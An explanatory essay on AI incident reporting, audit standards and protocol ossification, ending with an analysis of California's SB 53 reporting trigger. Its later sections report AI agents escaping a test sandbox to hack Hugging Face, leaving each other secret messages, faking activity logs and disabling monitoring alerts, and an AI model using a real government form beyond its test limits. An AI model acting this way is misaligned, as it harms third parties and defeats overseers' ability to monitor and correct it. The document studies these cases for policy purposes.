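# Keeping AI audit and reporting standards adaptable as AI capabilities change

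## What AI incident reports, model cards and audit logs contain

AI audit and reporting standards set what AI developers must disclose about their systems, in what form and to whom. Most are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI (systems such as large language models that can serve many different tasks) by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. All three define a "frontier" model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and they put the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

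The information comes in four forms. An incident report covers a single event, a model card or system card is released with a model, an audit log records what a system does while it runs, and a third-party audit gives an outsider's judgement of the developer.

### Incident reports

An incident report describes one event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Developers usually write these reports because they have most of the evidence, and a government agency reads them. In California, members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal linked from the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

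The required contents are brief. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the portal must provide for four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", the law's term for an event that developers must report;
- a short and plain statement of what happened;
- whether the incident involved internal use of the model, that is, use inside the company.

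The developer has 15 days from discovery to file, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four items but sets a 72-hour deadline, as does Illinois.

Officials need an incident report to judge within hours whether anyone needs protecting. Later they may use it to ask whether the developer broke the law, and over the years the accumulated reports should help legislators decide whether the law needs changing. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and concluded that systems built both for learning and for holding companies to account are rare. The two aims conflict because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. Illinois has nevertheless combined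 them. Its Attorney General receives every incident report and is also the only official who can sue for penalties.

Volunteers also run incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, which collects submissions from the public. According to Wei and Heim, these databases often lack the detail engineers would need to prevent a similar incident.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its intended uses, test results and limits. The system card, which grew out of the model card, is much longer and describes the tests, risks and safeguards of a frontier model in detail. Customers read these documents to decide whether to use a model and for what. Researchers and officials read them to see which dangers the developer looked for before release.

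California's law requires a transparency report, which developers may include in a system card or model card. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their own published safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same list for New York.

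The items on these lists differ a good deal in how much discretion they give developers. Developers have no discretion in reporting a release date but plenty in summarizing risk assessments, since each company assesses risk under a framework it wrote itself. Two developers can therefore report quite different tests under the same item. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

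### Audit logs

An audit log is a record that software writes automatically while an AI system operates. A typical entry holds the time, the identity of the user or AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands), the action, the file or website it affected, and the result. The company running the system decides which events the software records and how long to keep the entries. Often nobody reads the log until something has gone wrong.

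After an incident, engineers and investigators use the audit log to work out what the system did, and managers use their findings to decide whether to switch it back on. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary guidance on this published in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before operation resumes. The quality of an incident report therefore often depends on the quality of the log. The "short and plain statement" in a California report is the developer's summary, and someone else would need the log to check it.

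### Third-party audits

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation examines a developer and writes a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as verifying the company's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on secure access to non-public information. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would read the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy. Insurers, investors and customers could then decide how far to rely on the company's claims.

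Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The level of assurance matters because audits vary so much in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, which they considered not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

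The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies part of this idea by requiring an annual audit of large developers. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess internal controls, list the people involved and their conflicts of interest, explain the method and the information reviewed, and sign the report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The audit is narrower than what Brundage and colleagues envision because it checks compliance with only one section of the act, which contains the safety framework and the transparency report. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit covers it only indirectly, through whatever the framework provides about identifying and responding to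 incidents.

### Where the instruments are mandatory

The table gives the start date of each duty under the main AI law in each place. As of 5 December 2026, only duties whose start dates have passed are in force.

| | Incident report | Model or system card | Audit log | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | none | none |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | none | none |
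| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | none | 1 January 2028 |
| European Union | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 | none for general-purpose models |

The New York and Illinois dates are in the acts themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the California date. From January 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they made under their safety frameworks, but it does not require them to have a framework until January 2028.

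According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for providers of general-purpose models start on 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model. This documentation is the nearest European equivalent of a model card, but providers need not publish it. Among these providers, only those with the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also report serious incidents.

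Logging falls under a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The EU postponed these rules in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms the December 2027 date in the table. High-risk systems built into other products have until 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly to give companies the necessary technical standards before the requirements took effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

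### Schema, taxonomy, reporting trigger and near miss

Four terms describe how these forms work, and a road accident form illustrates them all. After a collision, a driver fills in the date, the place, the vehicles involved, whether anyone was hurt, and the kind of collision. The form's **schema** is its list of fields and the values each field may take, such as a date or a yes or no. For the kind of collision, the driver must tick one of several boxes: head-on, rear-end, side impact, or single vehicle. An agreed set of categories like this is a **taxonomy**.

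Drivers must fill in the form only under certain conditions, for instance when someone is injured or the damage exceeds a certain sum. The rule that sets these conditions is the **reporting trigger**. A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a car braking hard and stopping just short of a child. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, so no form records it, although the road may be just as dangerous as one where a child was hit.

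The AI laws require a report when an event meets their definition of a critical safety incident, but they specify the report's contents only loosely. California requires four items. The date and the question about internal use have fixed kinds of answer, and the developer writes the other two in its own words. The statute doesn't set categories of causes or harms, although the office running the portal could add them.

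Near misses are harder to classify. Wei and Heim count them as incidents, along with events that did harm, but note that no agreed definition of an AI incident existed when they wrote. The federal guidance of October 2026 defines near misses separately. Hoefer gives the usual argument for collecting them, which is that they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

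### Why forms are fixed, and why that causes trouble

The simplest reason to use a fixed reporting form is that it makes incidents easier to count. From 2028, New York's AI office must produce an annual report with aggregated information on incidents, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. Neither can add up incidents that every company describes in its own terms. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten systems besides the main one contribute reports to the total, and some of those reports describe a collision that someone else has already reported. These duplicates are far easier to recognise when every report gives the date, place and aircraft in the same way.

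Fixed forms also let outsiders compare companies. The California Legislature found that developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent enough to protect the public, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting"; New York adopted almost the same words. Enforcement also depends on a list of required contents, because a court can judge whether a document complies only by comparing it with what the law required. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The Illinois General Assembly also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form so that others can verify developers' claims more easily.

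A reporting form covers only what its drafters foresaw. AI capabilities change within months, and laws and technical standards usually take longer to amend, so over time the form omits what matters most about the newest systems. If reporters can instead write whatever they like, a regulator cannot compare accounts that cover different things, and a court cannot easily punish a company for omitting something that no rule required. Using software to sort the free text into categories afterwards does not recover facts that the reporter left out.

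An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how a report form can leave out the facts worth recording. As Hoefer recounts, the company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application during a test. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. A conventional cybersecurity report describes an attack on a system, but nobody had attacked the model, and the department said its own systems were never compromised. A useful report would record the model's instructions, the limits of the test and how the model came to go outside them. Someone designing a report form for chatbots a few years earlier would have had little reason to include fields for these facts.

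Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and expire when those no longer hold.

The problem for lawmakers is partly one of timing. Rules made too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed in the meantime. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, calls this an evidence dilemma. California requires disclosure first, so that the resulting evidence can be used to write better rules later. That seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on which fields the reporting form includes. If they leave out what is new about a system, legislators may have little sign that anything is missing.

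## What ossification means

Leaving room for additions is one way to keep a reporting form from going out of date. Internet engineers have done this for decades with protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, but have often found years later that nobody could use the room they had left. They call this **ossification**, which means that a standard loses its practical ability to change because those who depend on it have come to assume its present form.

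The text of an ossified standard still permits changes, but the software and equipment around it can no longer handle them. In *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, a 2017 post for the network company Cloudflare, Sullivan borrows the engineer Adam Langley's comparison to a door hinge, which is more likely to rust shut if people rarely open the door.

### How a protocol ossifies

Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, collected examples for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the internet's technical design. Most of them follow roughly the same sequence:

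1. Designers provide an extension point, a place in the standard where people can add new values, fields or rules without replacing the whole. A version number is a simple example.
2. Nobody uses it. Early on, developers concentrate on making the basic functions work, and a version number has only one value until someone writes a second version.
3. Programmers write software that copes only with the usual values. Some of it runs on middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that inspect messages on their way from sender to recipient. According to Sullivan, programmers often test against the traffic they see on the network, so a program that mishandles unknown values seems to work perfectly.
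4. Someone sends a new value, and the faulty programs crash, time out or cut the connection.
5. The people deploying the change drop it. A browser maker whose update breaks websites will get the complaints even if the fault lies in somebody's firewall. To repair the fault, engineers must find the product responsible, persuade its maker to fix it and wait for the owners to install the new version.

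Even a very low failure rate can prevent a feature from being deployed. Very few network paths rejected TCP Fast Open, a feature for starting connections faster, but Thomson and Pauly report that engineers could not deploy it because it depended on support almost everywhere. Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several routes at once, met similar obstacles but did better because the connection continues without the extra routes when a middlebox blocks it.

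### Cases from internet protocols

Every packet sent under the Internet Protocol (IP) begins with a version number, which should have let devices tell IPv4 from its successor, IPv6. But some local network equipment treated every packet as if it had the IPv4 layout. To send IPv6 over Ethernet, the usual technology for wired local networks, engineers had to rely on a different label outside the packet. That label worked because Ethernet already carried many protocols, so equipment regularly handled different values there.

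IPv4's designers also reserved a block of addresses for future use without specifying a purpose. Engineers later used part of the block, but when Thomson and Pauly wrote, a sixteenth of all IPv4 addresses remained unusable because different equipment had come to treat them differently.

A standard can ossify even when it was designed to allow additions. When a browser contacts a server that hosts many websites, it names the site it is requesting. The designers of this feature allowed for several types of name, but there has only ever been one, the domain name. Software now handles other types so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding any.

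The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, had a similar problem with its record types. A new type took years of coordination before anyone could rely on it, so designers in a hurry put their data into an existing free-text record instead. One widely used system for detecting forged email works this way. New types became practical only after most DNS software had adopted a standard way of handling unknown ones.

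#### The 2019 DNS flag day

DNS also shows what it takes to reverse ossification. In 1999 engineers introduced an extension mechanism called EDNS, which allowed longer messages and new features. A server that did not support EDNS was supposed to return an error, so that the resolver, the program that looks up names for users, could try again without it. Some servers, or the firewalls in front of them, sent nothing. The resolver could not tell this silence from a lost message or a dead server, so it waited and then tried again without EDNS. This workaround kept websites reachable, but it slowed lookups and gave the owners of faulty servers little reason to fix them.

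Several software makers and large DNS operators agreed to remove the workaround on or around 1 February 2019. They published a test for website owners on a shared site, DNS Flag Day, and warned that faulty servers might become unreachable. ISC, the non-profit behind the DNS program BIND, reports in *DNS Flag Day, was it a success?* that more than 96% of a million popular websites already passed the basic tests at the start of 2017. Progress on the rest was very slow until January 2019, when the deadline was weeks away. People tested about 4.8 million domains that month.

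The workaround disappeared more slowly. APNIC's *Measuring the impact of DNS Flag Day* (2019) describes an experiment with a server that deliberately ignored EDNS queries. Any resolver that still got an answer from it was using the workaround. Among 19,272 resolvers, the share without the workaround rose from 15% just before the flag day to 43.9% by August. Google's public service accounted for much of the rise, while OpenDNS, another large service, had not changed. The deadline therefore seems to have been more effective at getting faulty servers fixed than at getting the workaround removed. Thomson and Pauly count the flag day as a success, but one that needed an "enormous coordination effort" and cut off a small number of unrepaired servers.

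#### Email, and two useful comparisons

Email has largely escaped ossification. An email message carries a list of named header fields, such as "From" and "Subject", and every mail program must be able to read the list because delivery depends on these fields. People invent new fields all the time, so a program that could not skip unfamiliar ones would fail almost at once.

SIP, a protocol for internet telephony, uses the same basic design but works slightly less well. Many SIP networks contain intermediary devices that don't ignore unknown fields, so new fields don't reliably reach the other end, and new features are delayed even though calls still work.

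The network management protocol SNMP changed versions successfully, even though its software had never handled a version change before. The first version required software to discard any message whose version number did not match and do nothing more, and old software did so when later versions appeared. Disuse is therefore a serious risk but perhaps not enough on its own to cause ossification, at least where the rule for unknown values is too simple to get wrong.

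### How TLS 1.3 came to look like TLS 1.2

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Under the original design, the browser sends the number of the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version both support. For historical reasons, TLS 1.2 uses the number 3.3, and TLS 1.3 was going to use 3.4. A server that did not recognize 3.4 should have replied with 3.3 and continued the connection.

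Some servers had already failed this test when browsers introduced TLS 1.2. They cut the connection when they received the new version number, so browser makers had browsers retry with older and older versions. This let an attacker fake the failures and push a browser back to SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS. In October 2014, Bodo Möller published POODLE, a serious attack on SSL 3.0. Firefox stopped retrying in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, by which time most of the faulty websites had fixed their servers.

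Scans in 2016 found failure rates above 3% when a browser announced version 3.4, as Sullivan recounts. The designers of TLS 1.3 had assumed that the problem was over. Browser makers did not want to bring back the retries or break 3% of the web. David Benjamin, an engineer at Google, proposed that the browser keep putting 3.3 in the old version field and list the versions it really supported in a separate extension. Servers already received new extensions fairly often, and most ignored this one if they did not understand it.

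In February 2017, middleboxes failed when Chrome and Firefox turned on draft 18 of TLS 1.3 for some of their users. For some people, every website worked with TLS 1.2 but none worked with TLS 1.3. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, withdrew the draft and spent months testing alternatives.

The version that worked made the opening exchange look to middleboxes like a TLS 1.2 connection resuming an earlier session. The designers had removed several old parts of the exchange, including a session identifier and a message called ChangeCipherSpec, but some middleboxes had treated these as essential. The designers restored these parts, which no longer did anything useful, and kept the new encryption the same.

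Rescorla (2017), in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, tested the disguise on about 160,000 Firefox users. Each browser tried each version five times in shuffled order. A version counted as failing only if all five attempts failed, so a temporary network fault was unlikely to count as a failure. The table shows his results alongside Chromium's.

| Share of connections or browsers failing | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, draft 18 | TLS 1.3, disguised |
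|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome test version, early round | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Chrome test version, late 2017 | 1.4% | not given | 1.2% |
| Firefox test version, late 2017 | 1.58% | about 2.9% | 1.63% |

In the Firefox test, failure rates did not differ significantly between the disguised version of TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2. For the undisguised version, Rescorla reported in October 2017 that additional failures were about 3.4% for Chrome, about 1.5% for Firefox and very few for Facebook. The companies had used different methods on different groups of users.

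A few products failed even with the disguise. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) reported that some Canon printers used a software library that had given the number 40 to an experimental extension, while TLS 1.3 used the same number for an essential one. A Cisco firewall product removed some unfamiliar items from the browser's opening message but passed others on, and servers could not connect using the altered message. Both problems look like mistakes rather than resistance, and Canon was already planning an update.

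The disguise is still in use, though the emergency that prompted it has passed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS standard, published the current edition, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, in July 2026. It fixes the old version field at 3.3 and tells servers to end the connection if they find any other number there, so the field can no longer be used to announce new versions, which was its original purpose.

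### Other reasons why standards stay out of date

A standard can be out of date without being ossified, and the remedy depends on the cause.

- **Obsolescence** means that a standard no longer does its job well, whether or not anyone can change it. SSL 3.0 was obsolete by the time of POODLE. Browser makers removed it immediately with little disruption, because few websites still depended on it.
- **Legal lag** is the delay before lawmakers respond to a new technology. More than two years after the release of ChatGPT, most countries still had no duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. No existing form was resisting change there, because there was no form.
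- **Lock-in** means that people keep using an old standard because leaving it would cost too much. Sullivan estimated in 2017 that a browser that turned off TLS 1.0 would shut out around 10% of its users. Those users needed the old version to keep working, whereas ossification stops a new one from working.
- **Capture** means that the organisations a standard is supposed to constrain gain control over its revision. Suppose that AI developers held most of the seats on a committee in charge of an incident form, and voted down a question about internal use because the answers would embarrass them. Every database could have handled the new question.

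One standard can have several of these problems at once. In 2017, TLS had both an old version that was too disruptive to switch off and a version field that nobody could use. Regularly using new values would have helped only with the version field.

### Whether reporting forms ossify in the same way

In AI reporting, the equivalent of a middlebox would be anything between the developer who writes a report and its final users that handles the report or relies on its usual form. Four candidates are plausible.

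- **Compliance tools** are programs that help a company fill in a report or help an agency receive it. If an agency's database accepts only the listed values, a new one may end up under "other" or fail to go in at all.
- **Auditors' checklists** turn a standard into a list of things to verify. It would be natural for the annual auditors in Illinois to start from the previous year's list. A developer could then disclose something new and important that no auditor examines.
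- **Laws that cite a standard by edition** can keep an old edition in force after the standards body has replaced it. California, New York and Illinois have done something similar by each writing the same computing threshold into law, so anyone who wanted a new common threshold would have to change it in three places.
- **Statistical series** lose much of their value when the categories change. If New York's AI office splits a category in two after a few annual reports, people who follow the trend will have a reason to object.

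The state reporting duties are too new for any of this to be evidence of ossification yet. The case for expecting it rests on five premises, some much stronger than others.

1. *The form has an extension point.* This is true in California, where officials could add categories and a developer can put any fact into the plain statement of what happened.
2. *The extension point goes unused for long periods.* This is only partly true. Developers must write the plain statement in every report, so it gets regular use, as email headers do. An agency's power to add categories could easily sit idle for years.
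3. *Other people build tools and habits around the usual contents.* This seems likely, because an agency cannot add up free text and an auditor needs a repeatable procedure. But Sullivan points out that ossification becomes more likely as more people write their own software for a protocol. The heaviest duties in the three states fall on a small group of developers, and an agency could telephone all of them before changing a form. Auditors, insurers and researchers will probably be more numerous and harder to reach.
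4. *New contents then cause failures.* A person who reads an unfamiliar answer does not crash. The likelier outcome is that the report arrives and the new fact gets lost on the way to the annual totals, which is closer to what happens in internet telephony than to the failures of TLS 1.3. This kind of failure is milder but harder to notice, since a broken website produces complaints within minutes and a missing row in a table may produce none.
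5. *The people in charge abandon the change.* Browser makers compete for users and have no power over the owners of middleboxes. A regulator with the right legal authority can set a date for a new form and penalise companies that ignore it. It should therefore find a flag day easier to impose than the DNS operators did, provided that it notices the problem.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that an "other" box or an unused power to add fields will keep a form adaptable, but a much weaker reason to expect AI reporting forms to become as rigid as the TLS version field. They may end up more like DNS, where people put new kinds of data in the free-text record. If adding a dedicated field takes years, reporters will probably put new facts in the narrative section, which makes them hard to count, though a careful reader can still find them.

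### Companies that gain from a missing field

The analogy is weakest on motive. Thomson and Pauly leave deliberate blocking out of their analysis. They attribute many of the problems to mistakes, neglect, and decisions made without enough context, and their remedies generally assume that nobody is trying to prevent change. That assumption doesn't always hold even for protocols. Some routers were deliberately set to block Router Alert, a feature that flags a packet for a router's attention, and many firewalls reject anything unfamiliar as a matter of policy.

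The assumption still suits most of the internet, because the companies at both ends of a connection usually want it to work. A printer maker gains nothing when its printers stop working with Chrome. But a company that reports an AI incident may well gain from a form that omits something. Suppose an agency proposes adding a field to the form for the instructions a model received before an incident. A developer might object because its reporting software can't handle the field, or because the answers would show that its instructions were careless. It could raise the same objection publicly in either case.

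This difference weakens the remedies that engineers rely on. Greasing, which means regularly sending harmless, meaningless values so that recipients keep tolerating unknown ones, can expose careless software but gives a company no reason to disclose more. Error reports help engineers because the people who suffer a failure usually want it repaired, whereas the developer may be the only one who knows what an incident form left out. Thomson and Pauly recommend only one strong measure, encryption that shuts out middleboxes, and they concede that it may not help against the authorised parties at each end, who cause most of the trouble. A developer reporting its own incident is one of those parties, and the agency cannot get the report without the developer.

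However, a developer with nothing to hide may still resist changes to reporting forms. If it files in three states, for example, it saves money when the forms stay the same. An agency could get some evidence of which problem it has by testing a new field before making it compulsory. If the field causes as much trouble for the agency's own database and independent auditors as it does for developers, the cause is probably ossification, and better software and more practice should help. If the field works everywhere and the only objections come from companies whose answers would look bad, the agency will need a legal duty to answer and some way to check the answers.

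## Reporting triggers that miss new kinds of events

A reporting trigger determines which incidents must be reported, so a better reporting form doesn't help with incidents the trigger misses. California's trigger had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

### The Hugging Face incident

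KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so it could measure their full hacking ability. It tested them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no route to the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because its servers might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

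Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) dates OpenAI's own disclosure to 21 July.

In August, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an independent report with more details. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had detected something irregular as early as May, but it limited the investigators to 18 days of activity. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. None of these accounts mentions a death or an injury.

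### Testing the incident against SB 53

California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The California Legislature listed four kinds, and the labels here are only for convenience:

- **Weights.** Someone gains unauthorised "access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, and this "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does.
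- **Catastrophe.** The clause reads "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control.** The clause reads "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The clause adds two conditions. The model must do this "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must do so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

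The catastrophe and deception clauses both depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

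- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Three of the four clauses are easy to apply to the Hugging Face incident. The weights clause requires a death or injury, so it is not met, whichever files the agents reached. The loss-of-control clause has the same requirement, so it is not met either, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense.

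The agents' conduct fits the catastrophe clause's definition in two ways, since they carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far too small to qualify. The existence of a catastrophic risk would not be enough, because the clause covers only harm that results when the risk materialises.

### Why the deception clause is arguable

Faked logs and secret messages look like deceptive techniques, but a lawyer for OpenAI could still ask whether the agents falsified records the company used for monitoring, and whether they did it to get around that monitoring.

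The evaluation exception is narrower than it first appears, because "this behavior" most naturally means the behaviour the clause has just described, which is deceiving the developer to get around its controls. Without the exception, a developer that tempts a model to disable a monitor, to see whether it will, might have to report a test that worked as intended. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, so on this reading the exception does not apply. OpenAI could reply that skilled hackers hide their tracks, so a test of hacking with the safety filters off also tests deception. The reply has some force, but hiding from the target of an exercise is different from hiding from the company running it.

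The exception appears only in the deception clause. If a developer lost control of a frontier model during an evaluation and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report it whatever the evaluation was for. Press reports have made the exception sound much broader. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described the reportable incidents as ones "that happen outside of an evaluation".

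The condition about "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to judge. It requires only a demonstration that a disaster has become more likely, not actual harm. The argument that the incident met it is fairly strong. Hundreds of agents got out of containment, worked together and attacked a real company, and agents with the same abilities might do far more damage to a hospital or a power grid. But the agents in this incident were apparently after the answers to a test, and Hugging Face stopped them. OpenAI might say that the incident revealed a faulty sandbox rather than a more dangerous model. The statute also sets no baseline for "increased", so the comparison could be with earlier models, the developer's previous estimate or the situation the day before.

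The developer makes this judgement first, because often nobody else knows about the incident. If a large developer wrongly decides not to report, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek.

A later disclosure by OpenAI raises the same difficulty outside an evaluation. According to Boone, the company reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The evaluation exception would presumably not apply to agents doing ordinary work, so a duty to report would depend on whether the agents used deception and whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public might not know if OpenAI had filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

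### What the state concluded, and what it did instead

Cal OES is the emergency office that receives the reports. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local gives his conclusion but no reasoning about the deception clause. The office's view carries some weight because it runs the reporting system, though a court could disagree.

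A spokesperson for the office later defended the outcome to Mission Local, saying the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Some limit is reasonable, because AI companies suffer phishing and stolen passwords like any other business, and reports about these would teach the state little about AI. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack. A trigger could easily distinguish such an attack from one on the company, so the office's reply doesn't show that this limit is in the right place.

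Because no report was mandatory, the state had to investigate to obtain the facts. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, and the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

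The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI disputes the complaint's overall account. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The spokesperson added that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

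A mandatory report would have given the state an official account within 15 days of discovery and made the incident eligible for the yearly summary that Cal OES must send to the Legislature from January 2027. It would not have given Bonta everything he wanted, because California's form has only four items.

The state might learn of such an incident in one other way under SB 53. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But these summaries cover assessments rather than events, so a developer could comply without describing any particular incident.

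### How the definition became narrow

California legislators were considering a draft with a wider definition two months before they passed the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes that draft. The committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the version that became law.

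| | Draft of July 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | No catastrophic-risk condition | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk: people | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
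| Catastrophic risk: events that count together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

Most of these changes narrowed the trigger. Lowering the required number of casualties widened it, but only for disasters so large that the government would almost certainly learn of them without a report. The single-incident limit could matter more for AI agents, which might cause many small losses over several weeks.

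The Hugging Face incident would probably have been reportable under the July draft. Investigating and repairing a break-in costs money, so OpenAI's loss of control may well have caused "damage to rights in money or property", although a lawyer could dispute whether repair costs count. The deception clause would also have been much easier to satisfy, because the only question left to argue would have been whether the evaluation exception applied.

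Legislators set the trigger well above anything that had yet happened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", partly by reducing certain categories "to those that actually result in harm". At the August 2026 hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

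Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that regulation should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener is not a neutral judge, since he wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time.

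SB 53's whistleblower chapter keeps a slightly wider definition, in which the weights clause also counts damage to property. That definition helps decide which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't affect what developers must report.

### What the yearly review covers

To keep SB 53 up to date with technology, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who must comply. The department is not required to review the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", which determine what developers must report.

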